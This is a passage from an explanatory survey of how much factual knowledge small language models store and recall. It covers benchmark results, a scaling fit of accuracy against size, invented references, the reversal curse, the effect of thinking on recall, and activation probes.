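| Qwen3.5 9B | 15% | 70% | 15% | −56 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 21% | 63% | 16% | −42 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 31% | 61% | 8% | −30 |

The index is a poor measure of knowledge on its own. Gemma 3 270M answered almost none of the test's questions correctly, yet it scored about the same as a model more than a thousand times its size because it gave fewer wrong answers. The index is more useful for estimating the risk of relying on a model's answers.

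Accuracy comes closer to measuring knowledge, but it also depends on how often a model attempts an answer. Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B each answered 8% of the questions correctly. The Gemma model attempted nearly all of them, so its 8% probably includes most of the correct answers it could produce, along with some lucky guesses. The Llama model may have declined some questions it could have answered correctly.

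Within the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy rises with size, from 1% at 0.8 billion parameters to 13% at 4 billion, 15% at 9 billion, 21% at 27 billion and 31% at 397 billion. From 4 billion upwards, accuracy rises by about 9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. A version with 35 billion parameters, which uses only 3 billion of them at a time, scored 20%, close to the 27-billion model, which uses all of its parameters. These results are for the models' reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. With that mode off, the 27-billion model's accuracy fell from 21% to 16%, so part of its score depends on those steps.

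Newer small models have not clearly improved on this test. Qwen3.5 4B answered 12.8% of questions correctly and its predecessor of the same size 12.7%, although the newer model gained 9 points on the overall score. Qwen3.5 9B gained 15 points overall over Qwen3 VL 8B but was less accurate on this test, at 15% against 20%. That second comparison deserves some caution because Qwen3 VL 8B also beat the 32-billion-parameter model in the same family, which is hard to explain by knowledge alone.

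Larger models show the same split between reasoning and factual knowledge. In April 2026, Qwen3.5 27B and a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 both scored 42 overall, but Qwen's AA-Omniscience index was −42, compared with −10 for GPT-5. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored −45 on the same index. Artificial Analysis concluded that models of this size could not close the gap through more reasoning alone.

Thinking Machines later released Inkling Small, which has 276 billion parameters, less than a third as many as Inkling. The smaller model scored slightly higher on GPQA Diamond, 89% against 87%, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model*. But on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 31% accuracy for the smaller model and 40% for the larger, and it calls lower accuracy typical of models with fewer total parameters.

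### Seven tiers of obscurity

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) compares many more models. Its probes are 1,400 factual questions whose answers a model must have stored because it cannot work them out. Li removed questions that a model could answer by applying a rule, such as those requiring arithmetic on years.

OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. It could not reliably supply correct answers to hard ones, so Li took those from Wikidata and from records of computer-science researchers. For each researcher, a model had to name the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Questions about researchers make up 43% of the three hardest tiers, so scores there depend heavily on this one kind of knowledge.

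Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six reference models, ranging from Qwen 2.5 0.5B to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tier 1 contains questions that the smallest model answered. Tiers 2 to 6 each contain questions that the next larger model answered but the smaller ones did not, and tier 7 contains questions that none of the six answered. A model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores.

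| Tier and example | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the capital of Norway | 87% | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| 2: the composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 60% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| 3: the founding year of Hunan Normal University | 13% | 51% | 84% | 99% |
| 4: the founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 5% | 26% | 71% | 96% |
| 5: the founding year of the town of Eliot, Maine | 0% | 3% | 30% | 95% |
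| 6: the founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 0% | 1% | 10% | 67% |
| 7: the water into which the Bolshaya Khopa flows | 0% | 1% | 6% | 20% |
| Average | 24% | 39% | 57% | 83% |

Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models, whose sizes are public and range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. With *N* in billions of parameters, it is

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀ *N*

The line gives 24% for a model with 1 billion parameters and rises by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, to 40% at 10 billion and 56% at 100 billion. The average gives equal weight to tiers of very different obscurity, so these percentages are not shares of all the facts in the world. The Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved on the one with 1 billion mostly in tiers 2 to 4. It answered nearly all the common reference questions and about half of those in tier 3, but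 almost none from tier 5 upwards.

Size accounts for 91% of the variation in the models' scores, but Li's selection of questions probably contributes to this close fit. Li sorted the questions into tiers by which sizes of model could answer them, and dropped about 15% of the candidates because a smaller reference model got them right and a larger one got them wrong. Such questions were often ambiguous, but removing them also removes cases in which size did not help. Li checked the fitted line by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its size from its score, with a median error of a factor of 1.48. This shows that the line carries over to other models, but the check used the same questions, so it does not test the effect of selecting them.

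Models of similar size can still score quite differently. Mistral's Ministral 8B scored 46% and NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scored 34%. On the line, that gap corresponds to a more than fivefold difference in size.

The results for the smallest models also contain noise. Gemma 3 270M got 8% in tier 3 but 17% in tier 5 and 12% in tier 7. More than a third of its total came from the three hardest tiers, where Llama 3.2 1B got nothing. Knowledge can hardly explain this, since Gemma got only 30% in the easiest tier. Li gives half credit for naming a researcher's field without any supporting detail, so a model can earn points by guessing a popular field.

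For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number in use, explaining 67% of the variation compared with 41%. This agrees with the controlled experiments on invented biographies, in which parameters not used for a given word still increased how much the model could store.

### Newer models of the same size

Small models have improved quickly on many benchmarks. According to the "Densing Law", capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. At that rate, a model could match one about 11 times its size from a year earlier. If the trend applied to factual knowledge, small models would soon store facts that only large models store today.

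Li tested this with 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, by adding the release date to the equation:

accuracy = *b*₀ + *b*₁ log₁₀ *N* + *b*₂ × months

Here *b*₂ is the monthly gain at a fixed size. In this set of models, a tenfold increase in size added 14.9 percentage points. If effective size doubled every 3.5 months, as the Densing Law predicts, the monthly gain should be 14.9 × log₁₀ 2 / 3.5, or about 1.3 points. Li measured a gain of 0.13 points (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), which is far below that prediction and not significantly different from zero.

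The interval does not rule out slow progress. At its upper end, accuracy would rise by 4 points a year, enough for a model to match one 1.8 times its size from the year before.

Scores on several other benchmarks rose much faster. Li estimated from developers' published scores that models of a fixed size gained 2.0 points a month on GPQA Diamond, 0.8 on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU exam questions), and 0.6 on MMLU itself. The monthly gain on SimpleQA, which tests only facts, was 0.03 points. Only ten of the open models had SimpleQA scores, and developers seldom publish them for very small models, so the SimpleQA result mainly supports the pattern among larger models.

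Google's Gemma improved in overall score from one generation to the next, but its accuracy on Li's questions barely changed. Without a reasoning mode, Gemma 3 had an overall score of 10 from Artificial Analysis in 2025, and Gemma 4 31B had 32 a year later. On Li's questions, Gemma 3 27B scored 46.5% and Gemma 4 31B scored 47.0%.

Scores in some model families changed noticeably. Across three successive generations, Qwen models of 7 to 9 billion parameters rose from 34% to 42% and then 44%. The later two used a reasoning mode, but that probably does not explain the whole rise, because it added only 2.3 points on average across the 30 pairs of models that Li compared. Meta's 8-billion-parameter model fell from 44% for Llama 3 to 39% for Llama 3.1. Better training can evidently raise the recall of a particular small model, even though the average for a given size has hardly moved.

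The result limits the scope of the Densing Law but does not refute it, although Li calls the result a "falsification". Li agrees that reasoning and instruction-following have become more efficient. A model can save space by learning one method for solving equations and applying it to many problems, but it has to store a fact like the founding year of a small museum separately.

More recent models offer a way to test the distinction. Willison (2026) reported in August that Qwen 3.8 27B was one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, on Artificial Analysis's overall score. On the factual questions, Li's line predicts a score of about 47% for a model with 27 billion parameters, whereas GLM-5.2 scored 72%. If Qwen 3.8 27B scored close to 72%, it would be strong evidence that facts can be compressed after all.

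### The dispute over scoring

Li mainly wanted to use the line to estimate the size of closed models from their scores, since their developers do not publish it. The first version of the paper gave estimates of several trillion parameters. An independent check then found that Li's description of the scoring did not match the calculation, and that the estimates depended heavily on how wrong answers were scored.

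That version subtracted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed freely could have a negative score in a tier. Gemma 3 4B, for example, got 26% of tier 3 right and 73% wrong, a net score of −47%. The paper said that such scores remained negative, but the calculation raised them to zero. This raised small models' scores most, because they guessed wrongly most often. It also made the line flatter, so a given high score corresponded to a larger estimated size.

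In Li's revised paper, the estimate for GPT-5.5 with a one-point penalty is 4.9 trillion parameters if negative scores are raised to zero and 1.5 trillion if they stay negative. Li now gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, so no score can be negative. The new estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

The revision also removes 89 questions, mostly because they were ambiguous between researchers or places with the same name. An AI coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under Li's direction, so outside checks of the details are especially useful.

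The size estimates for closed models remain uncertain, but this has little bearing on small open models, whose sizes are public. Their accuracy is the share of questions they answered correctly, apart from the half credit on researcher questions. Most of the ambiguous questions were in tiers where small models scored low anyway.

How wrong answers are scored matters for judging a small model's reliability. When wrong answers carry a full penalty and scores can fall below zero, a tenfold increase in size raises the score by almost 30 percentage points instead of 16. Small models fall further behind on this measure because they know fewer facts and also give many wrong answers.

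### Well-known things with little-known dates

Li found that models had unusual difficulty with the opening years of bridges such as the Jubilee Bridge. They knew the opening years of the 20 bridges in the question set about 22 percentage points less often than the bridges' prominence would suggest, where prominence is the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on the subject. They did even worse on the founding years of towns and other places, 31 points below expectation. They did 20 points better than expected on the founding years of academic journals.

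Li attributes these differences to how people write about each subject. A text about a bridge usually gives its name but seldom the year it opened. A town's founding date may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia article, while other pages mention the town for its weather, sport or transport. Journals appear in many bibliographies, which are full of publication dates.

Models recall names more often than years, and the gap is wider for better-known subjects. For subjects with articles in one to five languages, models correctly gave 30% of the names and 26% of the years. For those with articles in at least 16 languages, they correctly gave 73% of the names and 47% of the years.

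Models also tend to guess when asked for dates, because any year from a plausible period fits the question. They gave wrong answers to 37% to 47% of the questions about years, but to fewer than 1% of those about capitals.

After Li accounted for citation counts in the questions about researchers, models recognised 23% of people with common East Asian surnames or a single initial for a given name, and 45% of those with distinctive names. When many people share a name, text about the others does little to help a model learn about the right one.

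Li did not count how often each fact appears in the training text, so the explanation relies on indirect measures. Across 78 of the subjects, the number of visits to their English Wikipedia page correlated at 0.77 with how often models knew the answer, where 1 would be a perfect match. The number of language editions correlated at only 0.50, across a larger set. Page visits better reflect how much people write about a subject in English, but they do not measure how often texts give a particular date.

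### Real and invented scholarly references

Researchers had linked rare facts to wrong answers well before the current generation of small models. In 2023, Kandpal and others found that models answered questions more accurately when more training documents mentioned the subject. The same year, Mallen and others, who created the PopQA question set, found that models were reliable only for popular subjects. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) combined model size and topic frequency in one formula.

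Thirty-eight models were asked for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from "energy" to "school dropout prevention in rural areas". A verification service called SourceVerify looked up each of the 8,913 references in scholarly databases and compared the title, authors, year, venue and identifier. Matching details raised a reference's score and contradictory ones lowered it. Another language model scored the reference's relevance to the topic. Multiplying the two scores gives each reference a quality score between 0 and 1.

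One of the paper's authors co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four validated it. Human reviewers checked 288 references and agreed with the service on 94% of their ratings. Its only mistakes were failing to confirm real papers, usually because the model had got a detail wrong, so the published scores may be slightly too low.

The formula is based on 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, all of which use their full set of parameters for every word:

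quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

*P* is the model's size in billions of parameters, and *S* is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications. The sigmoid function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Its curve rises most steeply in the middle and is nearly flat at both ends.

OpenAlex lists 8.6 million works on energy, the most common of the 24 topics. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the sum in brackets is 1.34 + 3.19 − 5.19 = −0.66, which gives a quality of 0.34. The table shows the results for four topics and three model sizes.

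| Topic | Works in OpenAlex | 1 billion | 8 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 8.6 million | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Climate change | 1.2 million | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| Mini-grid electrification | 747 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas | 32 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.35 |

According to the formula, a model needs about 22 billion parameters to reach a quality of 0.5 on energy and about 1.1 trillion to reach it on rural school dropout. The largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. An average over all topics would hide that difference.

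Smith and colleagues explain the curve in terms of signal and noise. A model represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the concepts overlap and interfere with one another. A larger model has more room to keep them apart, which reduces the noise, while frequent mentions strengthen the signal. The researchers chose the sigmoid because it fits this explanation, and they do not claim to have derived it or ruled out other curves.

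Size appears to matter much more than frequency in this formula. A model a tenth the size would need about 1,600 times as many works on a topic to make up for the difference. In the controlled experiments on biographies mixed with web text, a fact needed to be only about 14 times as common. The two figures measure different things, and the number of works on a topic is only a weak substitute for the frequency of a single reference. Ten times as many papers on energy would mostly give the model more titles to learn, without making each paper appear ten times as often in the training text.

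The study's citation data comes closer to testing knowledge of individual facts. The median reference that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The smaller model mostly recalled heavily cited papers, while the larger one also recalled less famous work.

The smallest models produced what the paper describes as templates. The service could verify only 22 of the 215 references that Llama 3.2 1B wrote. Eight of the model's nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971), with different publication years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under every topic. These models had learned to put an author, year, title and publisher in the right order, and filled the fields with common names.

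The shift from invention to recall was gradual as models grew. The service fully verified 30% of the references from Llama 3.1 8B, 63% from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 72% from a 405-billion-parameter one. It could not confirm 42%, 18% and 13% respectively. The rest were partly correct, often real papers with a wrong detail. Readers may find these harder to catch than wholly invented references, because searching for the title does find a paper.

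### What size does not explain

The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality across models and topics. Much of the rest comes from differences between model families. Llama 3.1 8B had an average quality of 0.32, while Qwen3 8B, which is the same size, had 0.05 without its reasoning mode. The larger Gemma 3 12B had 0.11. Parameter count alone therefore poorly predicts how well a particular small model will recall references.

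Differences in training text are one likely reason. Developers choose different sources and include different amounts of each, and a model that has seen more scholarly writing should recall more references. Smith and colleagues had no access to the training data of any model they tested, and they also note that data quality tends to change along with size from one generation to the next. The study can show that larger models recall more, but not how much they would gain from size alone.

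Refusals also affect comparisons between models. On Li's questions, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73%, while the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%. In tier 5, the older model declined 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%. Some knowledge may have been lost between the two models, but most of the drop more likely comes from a change in when the model declines. Small Gemma models rarely declined, even in the three hardest tiers, where 89% to 97% of their failures were wrong answers rather than refusals. Li's revised scoring has no penalty for wrong answers, so a model that guesses gains points whenever a guess is right.

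The scholarly-reference study used only English, and Li's published sample questions are also in English. Smith and colleagues expect models to recall less in languages with far less training text, and think both the level and the slope of the curve could change. A small model's score on English questions therefore can't be used to estimate how many facts it can give in Swahili.

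## Testing whether a missing fact was never stored or cannot be recalled

When a model gives the wrong opening year for the Jubilee Bridge, a closed-book test cannot show whether it never stored the year or stored it but failed to recall it. To tell the two cases apart, researchers give the model more context, reverse the question, let it write out its reasoning, restrict the answers it can give, or look for the fact in its internal activations.

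### Ten questions about each fact

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues introduced WikiProfile, a test with ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

Two of the ten questions test encoding, meaning whether the model has stored the fact in its parameters. The model sees the Wikipedia text up to the point where Paterson's name appears, typically about 100 words. It then either continues the text or answers a question about the missing name. Four more test recall without the passage. Two are direct questions, whose answer is Paterson, and two are reverse questions, whose answer is the band. In each pair, one question stays close to Wikipedia's wording and the other is phrased more like ordinary speech. The last four repeat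 the recall questions as multiple choice.

Each model answered every question eight times, and another language model graded the answers. A question's grade *g* is the number of right answers divided by the number of right and wrong ones, leaving out answers that were only partly right or impossible to grade. The definitions are then:

encoded: *g* > 0.5 on **at least one** of the two encoding questions

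known: *g* > 0.5 on **all four** recall questions

The researchers tested recall with and without "thinking", their term for reasoning before answering. They tested encoding only without thinking, because a model that thinks first might work out the answer from other facts. They used the results to sort each fact into one of five profiles.

| Profile | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5 |
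|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure: neither encoded nor known | 85% | 57% | 35% | 23% | 4% |
| Recall failure: encoded, but not known even with thinking | 13% | 29% | 33% | 32% | 12% |
| Recall with thinking: encoded, but known only with thinking | <1% | 4% | 7% | 9% | 22% |
| Direct recall: encoded, and known without thinking | 1% | 10% | 24% | 36% | 62% |
| Inference without encoding: not encoded, but known with thinking | <1% | <1% | 1% | <1% | 1% |

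### Why the smallest models fail

The paper's main conclusion is that recall, not storage, now limits how many facts a model can give. This holds for the strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which encode 95% to 98% of the facts, but not for the smallest ones. Of the facts that Gemma 3 1B did not know even with thinking, 87% were encoding failures, compared with 66% for the 4B model and 52% for the 12B. Among these Gemma models, only the 27B had more recall failures than encoding failures.

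The smallest Gemma models store fewer facts than the larger ones and can also recall a smaller share of those they store. Direct recall rose from 6% of encoded facts in the 1B model to 24%, 37% and 47% in the larger models. Calderon and colleagues also conclude that making a model larger does not necessarily improve its recall, because recall failures rose from 13% of all facts to about a third. But this measure can rise even as recall improves, since larger models have more encoded facts that they can fail to recall.

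Large and small models show a similar difference on rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It directly recalled 85% of the encoded facts in the first group but only 63% in the second, so it struggled with rare facts mostly because it could not recall them directly. The three smaller Gemma models did not follow this pattern. In the 4B model, the encoding gap between popular and rare facts was much larger, so many of the rare facts were missing.

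Some of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions, since a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two questions but as knowing it only if it passes all four. If a model had an independent 80% chance of passing each question, it would count as encoding 96% of the facts but knowing only 41%. In practice the chances are not independent, so the real effect is probably smaller. Grading also affects the smallest model's results. The share of facts it encoded rose from 14% to 22% when the researchers gave credit for partly right answers.

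Rewording the questions made no significant difference to the scores in any of 104 comparisons. Individual answers may still have changed, because a model can miss one fact and recall another without changing its average. The tested facts come from Wikipedia, which developers commonly include in training data, so a small model has probably encoded even fewer of the facts that appear only on a handful of local websites.

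### Facts that work in one direction

A model may be able to name Bobby Paterson as Love and Money's bassist but not name the band when asked which one Paterson helped to form. Berglund, Tong and colleagues demonstrated this "reversal curse" with invented celebrities in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They trained GPT-3 on 30 facts that gave the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of" some film, and 30 that gave the description first, with each fact worded in 30 ways.

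When the description came first in training, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, supplied the name from the description 97% of the time. When the name came first, it never did, and it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Versions with 350 million parameters failed in the same way, as did a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Training on other facts in both orders did not help, nor did using 13 times as much text. The models could easily reverse a fact if it was in the prompt.

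Next-word training may explain why a model can recall a fact in one direction but not in reverse. A model trained on "Daphne Barrington is the director of" learns to predict the film from the name, but not the name from the film. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this with results for GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in text, which scored about 80% on a reversal test on which Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their answers to reversed questions.

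Real facts often appear in both orders in training text, but not equally often. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity in only 33% of those pairs. Berglund and colleagues treat this as tentative evidence because they could not check how often each order occurred in the training text.

The gap was smaller on WikiProfile, where GPT-5 answered 83% of direct questions and 74% of reverse questions about facts it had encoded. In multiple choice, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the link in both directions but cannot always recall it. However, the options include the band's name, so the model may check each one by recalling the bassist in the usual direction. Lu and colleagues found that the two directions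 of a fact take up as much capacity as two unrelated facts, which suggests that models store them separately.

The direction of the question is a lesser problem for small models. When they failed on a fact, they most often failed both the direct and the reverse questions about it.

### What thinking recovers

Models trained to think before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. They recovered at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded, which suggests that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has stored.

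The Gemma 3 models had not been trained to think, so Calderon and colleagues prompted them to reason step by step. This recovered about 4% of the encoded but not directly known facts in the 1B model, 11% in the 4B, 18% in the 12B and 21% in the 27B. In the three larger models, it raised the chance of at least one right answer in eight attempts but made the models less likely to be right consistently. It also did not narrow the gaps between popular and rare facts or between direct and reverse questions. The researchers suggest that the benefit of reasoning depends on training a model to think, though the models they compared also differ in size and training data.

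In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons why thinking helps even when a question has no steps to work through. They first replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Its accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%. The repeated sentence contains no information, so the gain must come from the extra computation before the answer. The benefit shrank once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

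The second reason is that related facts make the right one easier to recall. Without thinking, the model named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal. The researchers took the facts it had recalled about the earlier kings, removed the statement that gave the answer, and put the rest into the prompt. The model then answered correctly.

The same process can mislead a model. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 41% of the SimpleQA Verified questions correctly when every fact in its thinking was correct, but 26% when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. A small model is probably more at risk because it has fewer correct facts to draw on.

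*Thinking to Recall* reports that Qwen3-32B, the weakest of its three models, gained the most from thinking relative to its score without thinking. Qwen3-32B is mid-sized, so the result may not extend to small models. Thinking can do little for the 85% of WikiProfile facts that Gemma 3 1B had not encoded and could not answer by thinking.

### Right answers in the wrong words

Some apparent failures of recall come from strict grading. When asked what the Washington Square Arch is made from, one model answered "marble", but the answer key had "Tuckahoe marble". *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues, 2025) avoided such mismatches by restricting what a model could write.

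For each question, the method takes a list of possible answers from YAGO, a database of facts, with one standard name for each answer. For a question about a programme's language, the list contains languages. The method arranges the names in a tree that branches wherever their spellings diverge. At each step, the model can choose only a token that continues one of the names. It still chooses by its own probabilities, and its parameters do not change.

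The researchers tested models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters on YAGO-QA, a set of 19,137 questions. Many questions have several right answers, so the score, F1, combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that the model gives. The maximum score is 100.

| Model | Free writing | Restricted to listed names |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 0.5 | 2.5 |
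| SmolLM2 360M | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.9 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.3 | 46.0 |

The 8B Llama model scored slightly higher with the restriction than the 70B model did without it. Comparing a small model under lenient grading with a large one under strict grading could therefore make the two look equally knowledgeable. The difference returns when both models have the same restriction.

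The two smallest models scored below 5.1, which is the score for always giving the most common answer to each type of question, such as "the United States" for every question about citizenship. Their results are therefore little evidence that they recalled facts about the particular people or things in the questions.

Strict grading does not explain the whole improvement. El Hamdani and colleagues also tested the models with one list of 3.6 million names for all questions instead of separate lists. The 8B model then scored 29.1, keeping about two thirds of its gain, while the 70B model scored 35.8, keeping only a quarter. The rest of the gain came from having fewer answers to choose from, which makes the task more like multiple choice. In one example, the restriction changed the language given for an Indian television series from Punjabi to Hindi, so it changed more than the wording.

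The results mainly cast doubt on tests that require an exact match. WikiProfile should undercount less because its grader is a language model, which can accept other names for the same thing. YAGO-QA also leaves out dates, because their wording is easier to standardise, so it could not include the year the Jubilee Bridge opened.

### Looking for facts in the activations

Activation probes test for stored information without requiring the model to write an answer. As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple program trained to predict a fact from these numbers.

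Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for the locations of nearly 40,000 places around the world in the Llama 2 models. They ran each name through a model and saved the activations at its last token, 4,096 numbers per layer in the 7B version. They then trained a linear probe, which predicts latitude and longitude as weighted sums of the activations. If the table *A* holds the activations, with one row per place, and *Y* holds the true coordinates, training finds the weights *W* that minimise

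‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

The first term measures the prediction error, and the second penalises large weights, which keeps the probe from fitting accidental features of its training examples. The researchers tested each probe on names it had not seen in training. They did the same for dates, such as when historical figures died and when songs, films and books came out.

The table gives R² for each model, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

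| What the probe predicts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of places worldwide | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Locations of places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Locations of places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Death years of historical figures | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

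The 7B Llama model did almost as well as the 70B model on places worldwide, which Gurnee and Tegmark had limited to those with well-read Wikipedia pages. All three Llama models did poorly on New York City, where many of the places are obscure, but the 70B model had its biggest advantage there. Among the six Pythia models, which have 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the larger ones also did better. The Pythia models did much worse than the Llama models, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama on 2 trillion.

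A probe can reach a high R² even if the model has not stored the exact answer. At an R² of 0.79, the typical error is still nearly half the spread of the dates, so the probe might predict roughly the right decade for a song but not the right year.

### Does the model know, or the probe?

A probe trains on thousands of correct answers, so it may learn to do the task itself instead of finding information in the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could succeed only by memorising them.

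A linear probe on ELMo scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, whose labels were meaningless. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. The larger probe's high accuracy on parts of speech is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes them, since it did almost as well on the control task.

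Researchers disagree about how to use this measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that choosing the most selective probe favours probes that memorise poorly and may be too simple to find what the model has learned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probe was applied to a model with random parameters. Control-task accuracy therefore depends on the model as well as the probe.

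Memorisation is less of a concern when the test items are new to the probe, as *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues. The items were new in Gurnee and Tegmark's tests. But a probe for locations can still add information that the model lacks. If the model represents only which country a place is in, the probe could learn where each country lies from its training examples and place every French town in the middle of France. The resulting world map would be fairly accurate.

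Gurnee and Tegmark checked for this by leaving a whole country out of the probe's training. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was, so random predictions would score 0.5. In the 7B model, the average error rose from 0.07 to 0.17 for the countries left out, still much better than chance. The probe usually placed a missing country correctly relative to the others but got its coordinates wrong. For New York City, leaving out a borough raised the error from 0.33 to 0.47, which is close to chance. The 7B model's activations therefore seem to contain a rough map of the world but little about the layout of New York City.

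### Answers that a model ranks first but never writes

Probes can also test whether a model stores answers that it fails to give. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, studied three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They collected 1,000 sampled answers to each question, along with the model's most probable one, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They defined knowledge as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer ranks higher:

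*K* = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs

They first calculated *K* from the model's outputs, using either the probability of writing each answer or the probability of saying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. They then calculated it from a linear probe trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the probe's *K* is higher than any based on the outputs, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

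One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model's probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, while the probe did so in all eight. The probe also ranked "Volvo Buses" first, although the model never wrote that answer in 1,000 attempts.

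Across the three models, the probe's *K* was on average 40% higher than the best score based on outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B, so models of similar size differ greatly in how much of their knowledge output-based scores miss. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it.

This knowledge is hard to use. Using the probe to select among the sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the choices raised it to 32.0%, but this requires already having the answer. Even then, the probe selected a wrong answer on about two thirds of the questions, which is consistent with many of the facts being absent from the models.

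The probe may also rely on general cues instead of stored facts. For example, the answer "Volvo Buses" shares a word with its question, and spouses often share a surname. Training and testing the probe on different facts stops it from memorising the answers but does not remove such cues. A further test could use wrong answers that contain the same cues, such as another person with the right surname.

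Calderon and colleagues instead interpret hidden knowledge as encoded facts that the model can produce only in the right context. Applying both studies' methods to the same facts could test this, by checking whether the model, when given the passage that leads up to an answer, produces the answer that a probe ranks first.

### Showing that a model uses a fact

A probe can find information that has no influence on what the model writes. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Gurnee and Tegmark did this with one neuron in Llama 2 7B whose activity tracked release dates. They fixed it at different values while the model completed sentences about when a famous song, film and book were written. Changing the value could change the predicted decade in all three cases.

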